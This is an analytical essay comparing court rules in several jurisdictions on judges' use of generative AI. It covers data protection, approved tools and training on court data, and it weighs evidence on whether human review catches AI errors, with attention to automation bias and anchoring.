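A family court judgment may name the children, their school and the doctor who examined them, and the court cannot publish it until someone removes those details. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports a speech in which Sir Colin Birss explained how English judges use AI for this. The judge writes the judgment in the normal way, the tool suggests changes for an anonymised version, and the judge accepts or rejects them. Most task rules would treat this as a safe use because AI has no part in the decision, but the judge has to give the tool the version that contains the names.

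When a judge submits a file to an AI tool, the text goes to a data centre, usually owned by the model's supplier or a cloud company, where the model processes it and returns suggestions. Copies may remain in the chat history and the supplier's logs, and the supplier may use the text to train its next model. Court rules cover different steps in this process, and a rule that is strict about one step can be loose about the next.

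| | Which tools | What needs extra protection | Where the data may go | Training on court data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Approved tools only | Private information stays out of public AI systems | UK only | Tool must have enterprise data protection |
| New York | Products on a published list | Confidential information and all filed documents stay out of public AI systems | Private tools run in the court system's own cloud accounts | A private tool may not share data with a public model |
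| California | Each court decides | Nonpublic information stays out of public AI systems | Not specified | A system that lets outsiders train on court data counts as public |
| India (draft) | Written approval for each purpose | Sensitive judicial data needs written authority to leave court systems | Court premises or a sovereign cloud, for sensitive data | Only with the AI committee's written approval |
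| Brazil | Court's own tool preferred; otherwise a private subscription | Sealed material, unless anonymised or protected | Isolated from other customers; no rule on country | Forbidden for private subscriptions unless expressly authorised |
| CEPEJ | Official tools under a public contract | Personal data, by replacing names with codes | Infrastructure under public control | Only with express authorisation |

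### Choosing the tool

English judges may use only approved tools, which Rose reports must store data in the UK, have enterprise data protection and have web access disabled. A central steering group assesses security and data protection before any new product or use goes ahead, according to Scottish Legal News. Every judicial device has Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI* explains that what a judge types into it stays private as long as the judge has logged in to an official eJudiciary account. The October 2025 guidance also tells judges to use AI tools on work devices, not their own, UK Human Rights Blog notes.

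The New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) lists six approved AI products, and nobody may use any of them for court work before completing a training course. Three are private tools that the court system manages, although one of these, the full version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, was unavailable when the list came out. The other three are listed as public tools and include the free version of ChatGPT. Paid ChatGPT subscriptions are forbidden, even though suppliers often give paying customers more control over their data. The court system probably doesn't want employees signing up to contracts by themselves, since it also bars them from using court devices for any AI program that requires a payment, a subscription or acceptance of terms, unless the court system has arranged access.

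In New York, a product such as ChatGPT can be both an approved tool and a public AI system. Whether a document stays confidential depends on what the employee types into ChatGPT, not on the tool's approval.

California's *Rule 10.430. Generative artificial intelligence use policies* defines a generative AI system as public if anyone other than court staff or judicial officers can access what the court enters or use it to train AI. A system that the court creates or manages is not public. This definition will stay accurate longer than a list of products, which the rule does not require. Under it, a product can become public when its supplier changes the terms, even if its name and appearance stay the same, so someone at the court has to keep reading the terms.

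Taken literally, the definition covers any system whose supplier's engineers can open the logs to investigate misuse, because that gives outsiders access to the court's data. The rule's definition of court staff probably solves this problem, since it includes contractors and anyone else working on the court's behalf. If it did not cover the supplier's engineers, few commercial products would qualify as private.

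The Californian rule has a larger gap in its scope. The policies it requires must cover court staff's use of AI for any purpose, but judicial officers' use only for tasks other than deciding cases. A clerk who uploads a sealed psychiatric report to a public chatbot therefore breaks the court's AI policy, but a judge who does so while writing the judgment might not. The sealing order and the ordinary duties of confidentiality still apply.

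Under regulation 11 of India's draft rules, each approval would cover the use of a tool for a particular purpose. A court with approval to use a tool to anonymise judgments would need a separate approval, with recorded reasons, before using the same tool to summarise them.

### What a judge may enter

New York has the strictest rule on input. Nobody may enter confidential, private or privileged information, such as docket numbers or the names of parties, into a program that does not run on a private model. A private model is one that the court system controls and that shares no data with a public model. Nobody may upload a document filed in any court either, even if the document is open to the public. The reason given is that a judge may later seal the record, or a lawyer may have failed to redact something sensitive, and entering the document into a public model makes the exposure permanent.

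ChatGPT, the best-known product on the list, therefore has almost no permitted use in a case. An employee can use it to write a job description or a speech. The family judge would have to use Copilot Chat to anonymise her judgment, because it runs in the court system's own Microsoft account.

California's rule is somewhat looser. It keeps nonpublic information out of public systems, so a clerk could paste in a public filing that contained no home addresses, dates of birth or other identifying details of the kind the rule lists. New York's argument is strongest for family and juvenile cases, where records may well be sealed later. New York's ban protects very little when the document is a published opinion in a contract dispute, which anyone can already copy from the internet, though it also causes little inconvenience as long as the private tool works.

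The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025), in an earlier version of the English guidance, told judges to assume that a chatbot discloses whatever they enter, even with the chat history switched off. It also told them to refuse phone apps access to information on the device. Rules about prompts would not prevent a leak through that access, because the judge has not entered anything.

India's draft defines "sensitive judicial data" to include any information that identifies a party, a witness or a lawyer. Nearly every case file qualifies because the lawyers' names are on the front page. Regulation 48 forbids moving such data to an external system, meaning any infrastructure that the court does not own, manage or directly control, without express written authorisation. The draft does not specify whether one authorisation can cover all transfers to a given tool. If it can, the clause adds little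 to the approval that the tool already needs, but if each transfer needs its own authorisation, no judge could use a commercial cloud product for daily work.

### Where the text goes and who controls it

Data residency means that the supplier stores the data in a particular country. England requires the data to be stored in the UK. This keeps the judgment where British courts and regulators can reach it, but foreign authorities may also be able to reach it. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, US authorities can order US companies such as Microsoft to hand over data they control, wherever the servers are.

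CEPEJ is more concerned with who controls the servers that AI runs on. It warns that judges who use unofficial AI services, free or paid, may unintentionally send case data abroad, mainly to data centres in the United States. Its guidelines describe general-purpose products from large technology companies as only a first step towards specialised models, which should run on public servers or, if they are commercial, on infrastructure that the authorities and the supplier control together. Most courts are far from this stage, and off-the-shelf products were the most common kind in CEPEJ's survey.

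India's draft would require suppliers to run any system that processes sensitive judicial data on the court's premises or in a "sovereign cloud". The draft does not define that term, which usually means a cloud service controlled by the state or domestic companies. It defines sensitive data so broadly that the requirement would apply to nearly every tool that reads case files.

Public control also carries a risk, because it may let the government see a judge's deliberations. CEPEJ accepts control by "governmental entities", and in many countries the justice ministry runs the courts' computers. A judge's prompts can reveal more than the case file does. They might show that two days before a hearing the judge asked for arguments in favour of dismissing the claim. If the claim is against the government, that prompt may be safer with a foreign supplier than with the ministry. India's draft at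 least addresses this risk by forbidding any use of AI that may compromise the confidentiality of judicial deliberations.

Brazil sets no rule on the country where court data must be stored. Under article 28 of Resolution 615, cloud providers must isolate a court's data from everyone else's, encrypt it and comply with Brazilian data protection law. Under article 16, contracts with technology companies must require them to obey Brazilian court decisions and must allow the court to end the contract if they do not.

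England's ban on web access prevents a less obvious leak of case information. A chatbot with web access may turn part of a prompt into a query and send it to a search engine, so the family judge's tool might search for the children's school by name. With web access off, the text stays within the service, but the model cannot check anything against a current source, which makes it less useful for legal work.

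### Training and deletion

New York's policy tells staff to assume that anything they enter into a public model "will immediately become public". This overstates the risk, because models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data and are unlikely to reproduce a particular judgment for another user. But no court can remove a document from a trained model, and the assumption is easy for staff to remember.

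England requires "enterprise data protection", Microsoft's name for a set of commitments to business customers, including a commitment not to train its foundation models on their prompts. India bans using personal data to train or refine AI without prior approval. The drafters placed this among the prohibitions that no authority may relax, although the prohibition itself lets an authority approve the training. In Brazil, article 30 forbids sharing data in the courts' custody with a service that trains on what users enter, unless the court has first anonymised or pseudonymised the data. Pseudonymised text has codes in place of names, so somebody who holds the key or knows the family can often still identify the people in it.

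CEPEJ has the clearest rule on deletion. Contracts should set a retention period and oblige the supplier to destroy the data when that period ends. Brazil requires products bought by courts to offer the option of not storing prompts or of deleting them. India's list of compulsory contract terms has no deletion clause. The draft's general principle of data minimisation limits what a tool may keep to what its purpose strictly requires, but a supplier and a court could disagree about what that means for a log file.

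The court should keep a copy of what the model produced, because someone investigating a bad judgment may later need to see it. The supplier should delete its own copy.

If information leaks, English judges should contact their leadership judge and the Judicial Office, which supports the judiciary, and report any loss of personal data as a data incident. In India, the supplier would have to report a breach "without delay" or risk losing the contract.

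### The terms India would require of suppliers

Regulation 46 of the Supreme Court of India committee's draft lists twelve subjects that every contract with a private AI supplier must cover. Several repeat the data rules. The contract must state who owns the court's data and the AI output, ban any use of the data beyond the engagement, and forbid retraining or fine-tuning on it without the AI committee's written approval. If someone develops a tool with court data or resources, the court must own the tool or hold a permanent royalty-free licence to it.

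Other terms require the supplier to report incidents, cooperate with audits by the court's AI secretariat, and provide "complete technical documentation" of the system's architecture and training data. The supplier must also document how "High-Risk AI Tools" reach their results, though the draft does not define that term.

The contract's remaining terms must state the consequences of a breach, divide liability between the court and the supplier, and indemnify the court for harm caused by defects in the product.

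A company that builds a transcription tool for one High Court could probably accept these terms. But the suppliers of the leading commercial models treat their training data as a trade secret and sell on standard terms, so the demand for full documentation might rule them out. An Indian court would then have to choose an openly documented model, persuade the supplier to make an exception, or ask its Chief Justice to relax the rule, which regulation 56 allows with written reasons. The draft would be more credible if it ranked the ban on training above the full account of the architecture, because the ban matters to every litigant and few people could understand the account.

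### Brazil's private subscriptions

Brazil's rules state the same preference as the others. Under article 19, judges and staff should "preferably" use generative AI through access that their court provides and monitors. But if the court offers no tool that is specifically trained and customised for judicial work, judges, staff and contractors may use private subscriptions for official business. An ordinary chatbot arguably does not meet that description, so private subscriptions may remain lawful even where the court has bought chatbot licences for everybody.

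Under CNJ's conditions, the user must take training, and the supplier may not use the data to train AI or for any other purpose without express authorisation. Users may not use these products for high-risk purposes. They also may not use them with sealed documents (records that the law or a court has closed to the public) unless they anonymise the documents before they reach the AI service, or technical and procedural measures guarantee the protection of the data and the people concerned. Judges must report their use of these products to their court, managers must report their teams' use, and the courts pass the information on to the national AI committee.

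These conditions would stop the family judge from doing what her English colleagues do. She has to remove the names before the text reaches the service, so she cannot use a private subscription to remove them. She could rely only on the second exception, which would be hard for her to meet because a single subscriber cannot inspect a supplier's servers or negotiate its terms. She would read the privacy page, choose some settings and decide for herself that they amount to a guarantee.

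As a partial safeguard, Brazil's national committee can examine a commercial product on its own initiative or on request, restrict it to low-risk purposes, and reconsider if the supplier changes its terms. A product is therefore available in Brazil until the committee objects, while England and New York require approval first.

The argument for Brazil's approach is that judges in courts without a good tool will use chatbots anyway and have less reason to hide it if it is allowed, so the court learns which products they use and for what. The argument against it is that the court has no contract with the supplier, so it cannot audit the service or claim damages for a leak, and judges keep their accounts, including the chat history, after leaving the bench. CEPEJ rejects private purchase for such reasons and wants courts to use commercial AI only under formal contracts between public authorities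 and suppliers. CEPEJ is right about sealed material, and Brazil's second exception should be removed. But using a private subscription to improve the wording of a public notice does no obvious harm.

### What approval does not certify

Under New York's policy, approval means that the court system's technology division has certified a product as safe "from a technological standpoint". It does not mean that the product is suitable for a particular task, and a judge or supervisor may still forbid staff to use it for a given job. The policy describes general-purpose AI programs, on public or private models, as unsuitable for legal research and legal writing because they may invent citations. ChatGPT and Copilot Chat are approved, but both are general-purpose programs, so under the policy they are unsuitable for finding precedents.

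Staff may use only the generative AI products on the list, which includes no legal research products. Read strictly, this rule forbids Westlaw's AI features, yet the policy also requires staff to verify the output of such features. The drafters probably did not intend a ban, but a cautious clerk could not be sure.

Courts certify a tool's security because it can be checked. A technician can find out where a product stores data, who can open it and what the contract permits, and these facts are the same whether the user is drafting a letter or a sentencing decision. Accuracy varies with the task, and Williams points out that existing studies of legal tools do not measure how serious the failures are or how likely users are to notice them. He argues that courts make up for this gap with procedures, including tool approval and compulsory training. If he is right, staff may mistake approval for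 a guarantee that a tool's answers are accurate.

India's draft comes closest to certifying that a tool is fit for judicial use. Before approving a system, the authority must consider its risks of error and hallucination "in the relevant judicial context", and may order a trial in an isolated environment to measure its accuracy. In England, the pilots tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. Neither arrangement solves the problem Williams describes, because a court still has to decide what error rate it will accept.

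Security settings can also make a tool less capable. Rozenberg's *Judging AI* quotes a part-time judge who finds the secure version of Copilot "not very adept". This is one judge's opinion of one product, but a chatbot whose security settings block web access has to answer legal questions largely from its training data, which is how chatbots come to invent cases.

### Unapproved use, and whether a strict list is worth it

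There is little evidence on how often judges and staff use unapproved tools. The American federal survey's figure for ChatGPT does not separate court accounts from personal ones. CEPEJ warns about unofficial services but gives no figure for their use.

There is even less evidence of harm. Neither CEPEJ's warning nor New York's policy cites a leak from a court. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a leak would be hard to trace, and the person best placed to report it would be the one who broke the rule. Any lawyer can look up a precedent that a judge has published and find that it was invented, but if a chatbot gave a stranger details from a sealed file, the stranger would not know where they came from, and the family would probably never hear of it.

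In some places, breaking the rule has professional consequences. The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats following the state supreme court's AI policy as an ethical duty in itself. Judges must also make sure that their staff know which tools they may use and what information they may enter into them. The risk of professional consequences may make an honest clerk less willing to admit breaking the rule.

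The drawbacks of a strict list are easier to see. According to Parallel Parliament, the Judicial Office bought 300 licences for the fuller version of Copilot in July 2025, all for leadership judges. Other English judges had the basic chat product. *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* (Rose, 2026) reports that the justice minister Sarah Sackman warned against a two-tier system, with City law firms at the cutting edge and courts "stuck in the analogue age".

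Under India's draft rules, a tool that summarises case files could easily wait a year for approval. The draft sets a thirty-day deadline only for decisions on administrative tools that use no personal data of the parties and resemble a tool the court has already approved. Any other tool needs a full impact assessment, and the authorities have six months after the rules take effect to settle the form for it. The committees that approve tools in the High Courts need to meet only once every three months.

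New York's policy applies to court work on personal devices, but the court system cannot easily see what happens on them. If the approved tool is poor or missing, a judge or clerk can photograph a document with a phone and ask a consumer chatbot to summarise it, and the court will have no record that the text was shared. A strict list of approved tools could therefore increase the leaks it is meant to prevent, though nobody has shown that it does.

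On balance, a strict list of approved tools is justified for case files, because a leak is irreversible and the people it hurts, such as the two children, had no say in the choice of tool. But the list has to include a tool good enough that staff do not want to use others, and the argument for a strict list is much weaker for work without case information. A court could easily test part of this by counting visits from its network to public chatbots before and after it supplies a decent approved tool, though the count would miss visits made on phones.

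## What human review requires and whether it works

An approved AI tool can keep a court's data safe and still get the facts of a case wrong. Court rules rely on a human reviewer to catch such errors, but they describe the reviewer's job in at least four ways.

Suppose a landlord sues to evict a tenant for unpaid rent. The file has 120 pages, and a bank statement on page 94 shows that the tenant paid most of the arrears before the landlord sued. An AI tool summarises the file. Every sentence of the summary is true, but it leaves out the payment.

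A rule that the judge must keep the final decision does nothing for this tenant, because the judge complies by signing the eviction order. A duty to check the summary for accuracy may not help, since the judge can compare each of its sentences with the file and find no mistake. If she has to evaluate the evidence independently, she will probably open the file and may reach page 94. If a named officer has to certify the summary, the court at least knows whom to ask afterwards, but the officer will find the payment only if they check in the right way.

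### What the texts ask for

| Text | Who reviews | What they must do | What it adds on method, record or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (draft) | The officer using the tool; for some tasks a nominated officer | Take reasonable care to verify; certify transcripts; evaluate adjudicative output independently | Written reasons, but only for skipping the check |
| England and Wales | The responsible judge | Review, verify and approve | Read the underlying documents |
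| New York | The judge | Validate output independently (committee's advice) | Nothing on method |
| Pennsylvania | Judges and court staff | Review output as they would a law clerk's work | Tracking AI use is good practice |
| Guidelines for US judges | A human | Always verify accuracy | Nothing |

Of the texts in the table, the English instruction to read the underlying documents comes closest to describing a method of review, and none specifies how long review should take. Williams likewise complains that New York's rules tell people to understand the tools, verify the output and certify it without suggesting how. A judge there isn't told, for example, what to compare a summary with. New York's rules on which tools judges may use are much more specific and have become stricter. Lebovits (2026), a New York judge, reports in *AI and the Courts* that the court system has removed ChatGPT from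 its approved list and blocked it on court devices.

The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board compares checking AI output to checking a law clerk's work. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a judge learns over several months which clerk skims the exhibits, and a clerk who ran out of time can admit it. The judge gets no such warning from a model, and its supplier may replace it with a new version next month. The board's advice on supervision is more useful. It says judges should let staff use AI only as much as the judge can adequately supervise. If two clerks produce forty AI summaries a week and the judge can check only fifteen, the clerks should produce fewer.

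The guidelines for American judges in Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* say a human must always verify what a generative AI tool produces. They warn about several psychological traps but do not say how to avoid them.

India's draft does the most to match human review to the task. It requires a "Designated Officer" to review each transcript and certify it as accurate. This is a judicial or court officer whom the authorities nominate to supervise, verify and take responsibility for a tool. If a tool checks for forged documents in administrative work, a human must review every output before anyone acts on it. For chatbots that advise litigants, the draft requires only human oversight of how they function, presumably because nobody could read each answer before it goes out.

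Document summaries get only the general supervision that applies to every permitted use. This seems the wrong way round, because summaries are harder to check than transcripts. An officer can check a transcript against the recording, and the people who spoke can often spot a mistake from memory, but someone checking a summary has to work out what it has left out.

### India's two exemptions from checking

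Regulation 8(3) of the Supreme Court of India's draft requires users to treat all AI output as advisory and to take reasonable care to verify it before use, but it makes two exceptions.

The first lets the officer responsible for using the tool "dispense with the requirement of verification" for reasons recorded in writing. The provision does not list acceptable reasons or require the officer to send them to anyone. For example, an officer who uses an approved tool to find precedents for forty bail applications due on Monday could give "Long list, no time to check" as the written reason. An invented precedent is most likely to get through when the officer is this rushed.

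The exemption has limits. No authority may relax the ban on using AI for adjudication or sentencing without a human in the loop, which the draft defines as mandatory review, supervision and verification. An officer therefore probably could not skip checking a proposed sentence. It is less clear that the ban covers a list of precedents or a summary of the evidence, though these can shape the result just as much.

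The exemption has harmless uses, such as when a judge already knows the precedent the tool has found. But it also gives officers an incentive to do a careless check rather than none, because they have to explain themselves in writing only if they skip it. An officer who glances at the output for ten seconds and calls that reasonable care writes nothing. The provision would work better if officers had to record what they did in both cases.

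The second exception covers tools that courts use exclusively for administrative work. If the AI secretariat certifies that a tool has "established reliability", the tool's output counts as verified without individual checks. This makes sense for routine tasks, because an officer who checks thousands of correct fee calculations will soon stop checking carefully. The American Bar Association similarly lets lawyers verify less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool.

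The draft does not specify what error rate counts as reliable or how many outputs the secretariat must test. It would require an audit of the tool at least once a year. Administrative errors can also decide cases. The draft counts issuing a summons as administrative, but if a tool puts the wrong address on one, the defendant may learn about the claim only after losing the case. With 50,000 summonses a year, an error rate of 0.2% would affect 100 people.

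The drafters should also settle whether regulation 8(3) or regulation 19 prevails when they conflict. A certified tool that detects forged filings would need no check under regulation 8(3), but regulation 19 requires human review of all the tool's outputs.

### What an adequate check involves

To check a citation, the reader first confirms that the case exists and that any quoted words appear on the page given. The reader then reads enough of the case to see whether it supports the proposition, and checks whether a later court has overruled it and whether it binds the court hearing the current case. A draft can fail this last check by ignoring the controlling New York appellate court or by applying another state's standard as if it were New York law, which Lebovits calls "jurisdictional slippage".

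Software can do part of this checking. Williams describes a 2026 benchmark by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson that tested whether AI systems could find errors planted in legal briefs. The systems reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names but were unreliable at spotting wrong page references and misdescribed holdings. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but most of the citations it flagged were correct, so a judge who relied on it would spend most of her checking time on false alarms.

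A translation needs a reviewer who reads both languages and compares the two texts. Names, dates, sums of money and negatives deserve extra attention because a small slip can reverse the meaning. Legal terms with no exact equivalent also deserve it. A judge who reads only one of the languages can spot a sentence that makes no sense, but not a fluent mistranslation. Translating the text back into the original language with a second tool would catch some errors, though both tools may make the same mistake.

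A reviewer needs to check an AI summary of a case file for both unsupported statements and omissions. Checking whether the evidence supports each sentence is quick if the tool links every sentence to a page in the file. To find omissions, the reviewer has to go through the file and check that the summary includes everything that matters. The links don't help with this, because a bank statement left out of the summary has no sentence linking to it.

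Invented cases are easier to catch than omissions because their names appear in the output, and anyone can look them up in a database. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, which are present in the output, from errors of omission, and argues that reviewing the output cannot find an omission even in principle, so the reviewer would have to redo the work to find it.

A reviewer can find some omissions in a summary without reading the whole file. If she knows what a rent claim usually involves, she would ask why the summary omits payments, and could search the file for the name of the tenant's bank. She could also list each side's main points from the pleadings, the documents in which the parties set out their cases, before opening the summary. These checks will help her find the omissions she can anticipate, but she will miss an unexpected fact in an exhibit that nobody mentioned unless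 she reads the exhibit.

A judge reviewing a draft of reasons has to make all of these checks and also ask whether the reasons are the ones that persuaded her. She can answer that only if she had reasons before she read the draft. Notes made at the end of the hearing would let her compare those reasons with the draft.

Lebovits offers judges and lawyers a four-part audit for AI-assisted writing. He tells them to confirm all cited material, including familiar legal standards; check that the text cites the leading cases and addresses the arguments and facts in the record; check that it is internally consistent; and revise it until it sounds like their earlier work. The first three steps could each expose an error. The revision may lead a judge to rethink a passage, but it mainly changes the style, and Lebovits acknowledges that careful editing can make AI use impossible to detect from the finished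 text.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

The most useful experiment concerns default judgments, which a court grants when the defendant does not respond. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond. The court's research attorneys must verify over a dozen legal requirements in each request for default judgment, and they have about four minutes on average to review a file of around 55 pages.

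Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that human review without AI had missed defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late, in 4% of the cases. It had also missed inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount in 10%, and errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment in 32%.

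They then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages it relied on. The user can open these passages in the original file. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes per case.

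Aided students averaged about 94% accuracy across seven requirements, compared with about 88% for unaided students, and were 26% faster. The gains were largest where a reviewer had to search many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment.

The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time on average. Students using it were about one percentage point more accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. On one requirement, whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, aided students did slightly worse than the assistant alone, so they must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

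Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes but also accepted some that unaided students avoided. In each group, eleven reviews involved a claim with a defect serious enough to bar judgment. Unaided students rejected eight of these claims and aided students rejected nine. The two that aided students accepted got past both the assistant and a trained reviewer who had more than twice as much time as court staff have.

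The study's main weakness as evidence about judges is that its participants were students new to the task who worked from a checklist of narrow questions. An experienced attorney might catch more than they did, or less if given only four minutes. A judge reading a free-form summary also has no such checklist.

How AI presents its help seems to matter a lot. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and co-authors in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting of the original text cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Worledge and colleagues also cite research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and evidence they could check reduced that tendency. A court choosing between a tool that summarizes the file and one that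 highlights passages in it should probably start with the highlighting tool.

In the large randomised trial with serving judges in Pakistan, a training course taught judges to check JudgeGPT's answers against legal sources, and the tool gave footnotes that opened the passages it had retrieved. Mehmood and colleagues measured use, cases resolved, appeals and the quality of written opinions, but these measures do not show how many errors the judges caught.

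The results on quality were encouraging. A language model compared opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. It rated the later ones better in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had the tool and targeted training, against 42% for the control group. The model's ratings matched those of two Pakistani lawyers about as often as the lawyers' ratings matched each other. However, this kind of comparison can favour a clear, well-organised judgment even if it omits the bank statement.

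About one in five of the judges' prompts asked the tool to do substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order, with little input from the judge. Review matters most for these prompts because the judge may have no view of her own to compare with the answer.

The English pilots also looked at how much checking is needed, but Scottish Legal News gives no figures from them. Figures would help other courts more than another instruction to verify.

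### Anchoring and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Anchoring is the broader tendency of people to stay close to the first number or opinion they see, even when they know it is irrelevant. The guidelines that Texas Bar Practice publishes treat the two as the same thing, but the remedies differ. Better information about a tool's error rate may reduce automation bias, but it may not prevent anchoring, because a judge can anchor on a figure she doesn't trust.

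Anchoring can influence judges' decisions too. The publisher Thomson Reuters cites an experiment by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich in which 167 US federal magistrate judges read about a badly injured plaintiff and set the damages. Some first had to rule on a meritless motion arguing that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from judges who had not seen the motion.

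Even a dice roll can act as an anchor. In a German experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave about eight months, and those who rolled a low one gave about five. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, lists several other experiments that found anchoring in jurors or professional judges, and some that found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

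None of these experiments used an AI draft. They make it likely that a draft proposing an eight-month sentence would pull judges towards eight months, but they don't show how strongly. A draft might anchor judges more than dice do because it comes with arguments, or less because judges can read those arguments and find them weak.

Earlier research on pretrial and sentencing risk scores shows that judges often ignore them. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and co-authors ran a randomised trial in which judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, the points-based score described earlier, in some cases but not others. Seeing it made little overall difference to their bail decisions. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which introduced risk scores for sentencing. Judges there gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they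 also systematically departed from the recommendations, especially by being lenient to young defendants. Stevenson and Doleac detected no fall in imprisonment or reoffending.

The Wisconsin result may understate the effect of a score that judges see in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who respond more strongly to recommendations when they see them in a larger share of their cases. If real judges behave that way, a trial that withholds the score in half the cases will show less automation bias than full adoption would.

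A risk score is also easier to ignore than a draft judgment, because a judge who disregards a draft has to write another one.

For high-risk systems, Article 14(4)(b) of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on it (*AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, 2025). Awareness may not be enough, since the German professionals were still influenced by a number they knew came from dice.

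### When review uses up the time saved

This example uses assumed figures. A court produces 1,000 AI summaries, and 30 of them (3%) contain a material error, meaning one that could affect the result. A reviewer who catches 70% of these errors finds 21 and misses nine.

Suppose reading a file and taking notes takes 30 minutes, while reading the tool's AI summary takes five. The tool then saves 25 minutes a file before any checking. Suppose also that longer checks catch more errors, but with diminishing returns.

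| Minutes per check | Assumed catch rate | Errors left out of 30 | Hours saved over 1,000 files | Extra hours per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30 | 417 | – |
| 5 | 50% | 15 | 333 | 6 |
| 10 | 70% | 9 | 250 | 14 |
| 20 | 90% | 3 | 83 | 28 |
| 25 | 95% | 1.5 | 0 | 56 |

If each check takes 25 minutes, the court saves no time. If the judge spends 30 minutes reading the whole file as carefully as before, the court loses 83 hours because she has also read the summary. Williams calls this trade-off the "verification-value paradox", in which verifying AI output often takes up most of the time the AI saved.

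As the last column shows, extending review from ten minutes to twenty takes about 28 hours of work for each additional error caught. That time is well spent if the error would have kept someone in prison for a month, but hard to justify if it concerned a small unpaid fee. A single review standard for all cases will therefore be too lax for some and wasteful for others.

If a better tool cuts the error rate from 3% to 1%, there are only ten errors to find, and each takes three times as much reviewing to catch. Reviewers may also become less alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Even if the court's reviewers caught 50% of errors instead of 70%, five would remain, still fewer than the nine left at the 3% error rate.

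The table also leaves out the errors that judges make without AI. If judges working alone overlook something material in 2% of files, they make 20 errors, and using a summary with a ten-minute check reduces that number. If they overlook something in only 0.5% of files, using the summary and check nearly doubles the errors. The Los Angeles audit suggests that the unaided rate can be high where staff are overloaded, but it offers little evidence about contested trials, where two lawyers point out what matters.

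### Does a duty of oversight do more harm than good?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, made the best-known case against relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After examining 41 policies, he argued that people mostly cannot spot a system's errors and override it at the right moments, as such policies expect. He argued that the policies also do harm by making it acceptable to adopt flawed tools, because a human is supposedly in control, and by letting the institution blame that human when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool is suitable and that evidence supports the kind of oversight the agency proposes.

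Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) share some of this pessimism about judges who use language models. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, they write that the human judge in the loop "can only do so much", and test whether requiring the model to reason in established legal doctrine would constrain it.

Green's criticism fits many court rules well. A court that requires a judge to verify output, without knowing how often judges succeed, treats review as a safeguard before anyone has shown that it works. But his claim about what people cannot do is too general to fit the evidence from Los Angeles, in which students with a well-designed assistant made fewer errors than students without it. Worledge and colleagues also did roughly what Green asks for by testing people and tool together before a court adopted the assistant.

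The usual reply to Green is to train judges. The targeted course in Pakistan led judges to use AI more for tasks whose results are easier to check, which makes review easier. The trial did not measure whether training helps judges resist a suggestion once they have seen it, so that benefit is less clear. A rule on which tasks judges may give the tool would not depend on how alert they are.

Another approach is to require judges to decide before they see the AI's suggestion. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes does this voluntarily. In areas of law he knows well, he decides the case and then has AI draft the ruling, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). The targeted training in Pakistan also seems to have led judges to reach the conclusion themselves more often and ask JudgeGPT to implement it.

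This is probably the best protection against anchoring, since a suggestion cannot influence a decision the judge has already made. But it brings back confirmation bias. A judge who has decided to evict will be inclined to accept a draft that supports eviction, including one that ignores the bank statement. Deciding first also requires her to know the file, so it works much better for drafting than for summarising. A court could ask her to spend a few minutes writing down the disputed issues before she opens a summary, so that she has something to check it against.

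Sampling reduces the burden on the individual judge. After the ordinary check, a court could pick 100 of the 1,000 summaries at random and have someone compare each with the whole file. At 30 minutes each, this takes 50 hours. If nine errors remain among the 1,000, the sample will contain about one on average, with a 39% chance of containing none. A court can therefore use sampling to detect a bad tool, but it will miss most of the individual errors, and the tenant's case is probably not in the sample.

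A court could test this more directly by planting known omissions in 50 summaries of old files, giving the summaries to judges and staff under normal time pressure, and counting how many of the omissions they find. This would replace the assumed 70% with a measured figure for that court and tool, without putting any litigant at risk.

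## When AI use must be disclosed, and to whom

Telling the parties before the ruling that the judge was working from an AI summary could have helped the tenant whose rent payment the summary left out. The tenant's lawyer could have pointed the judge to the bank statement on page 94. If the judge had mentioned the summary only in the eviction order, the tenant would have learned how the mistake may have happened, but anyone reading the order could already have seen that it ignored the payment.

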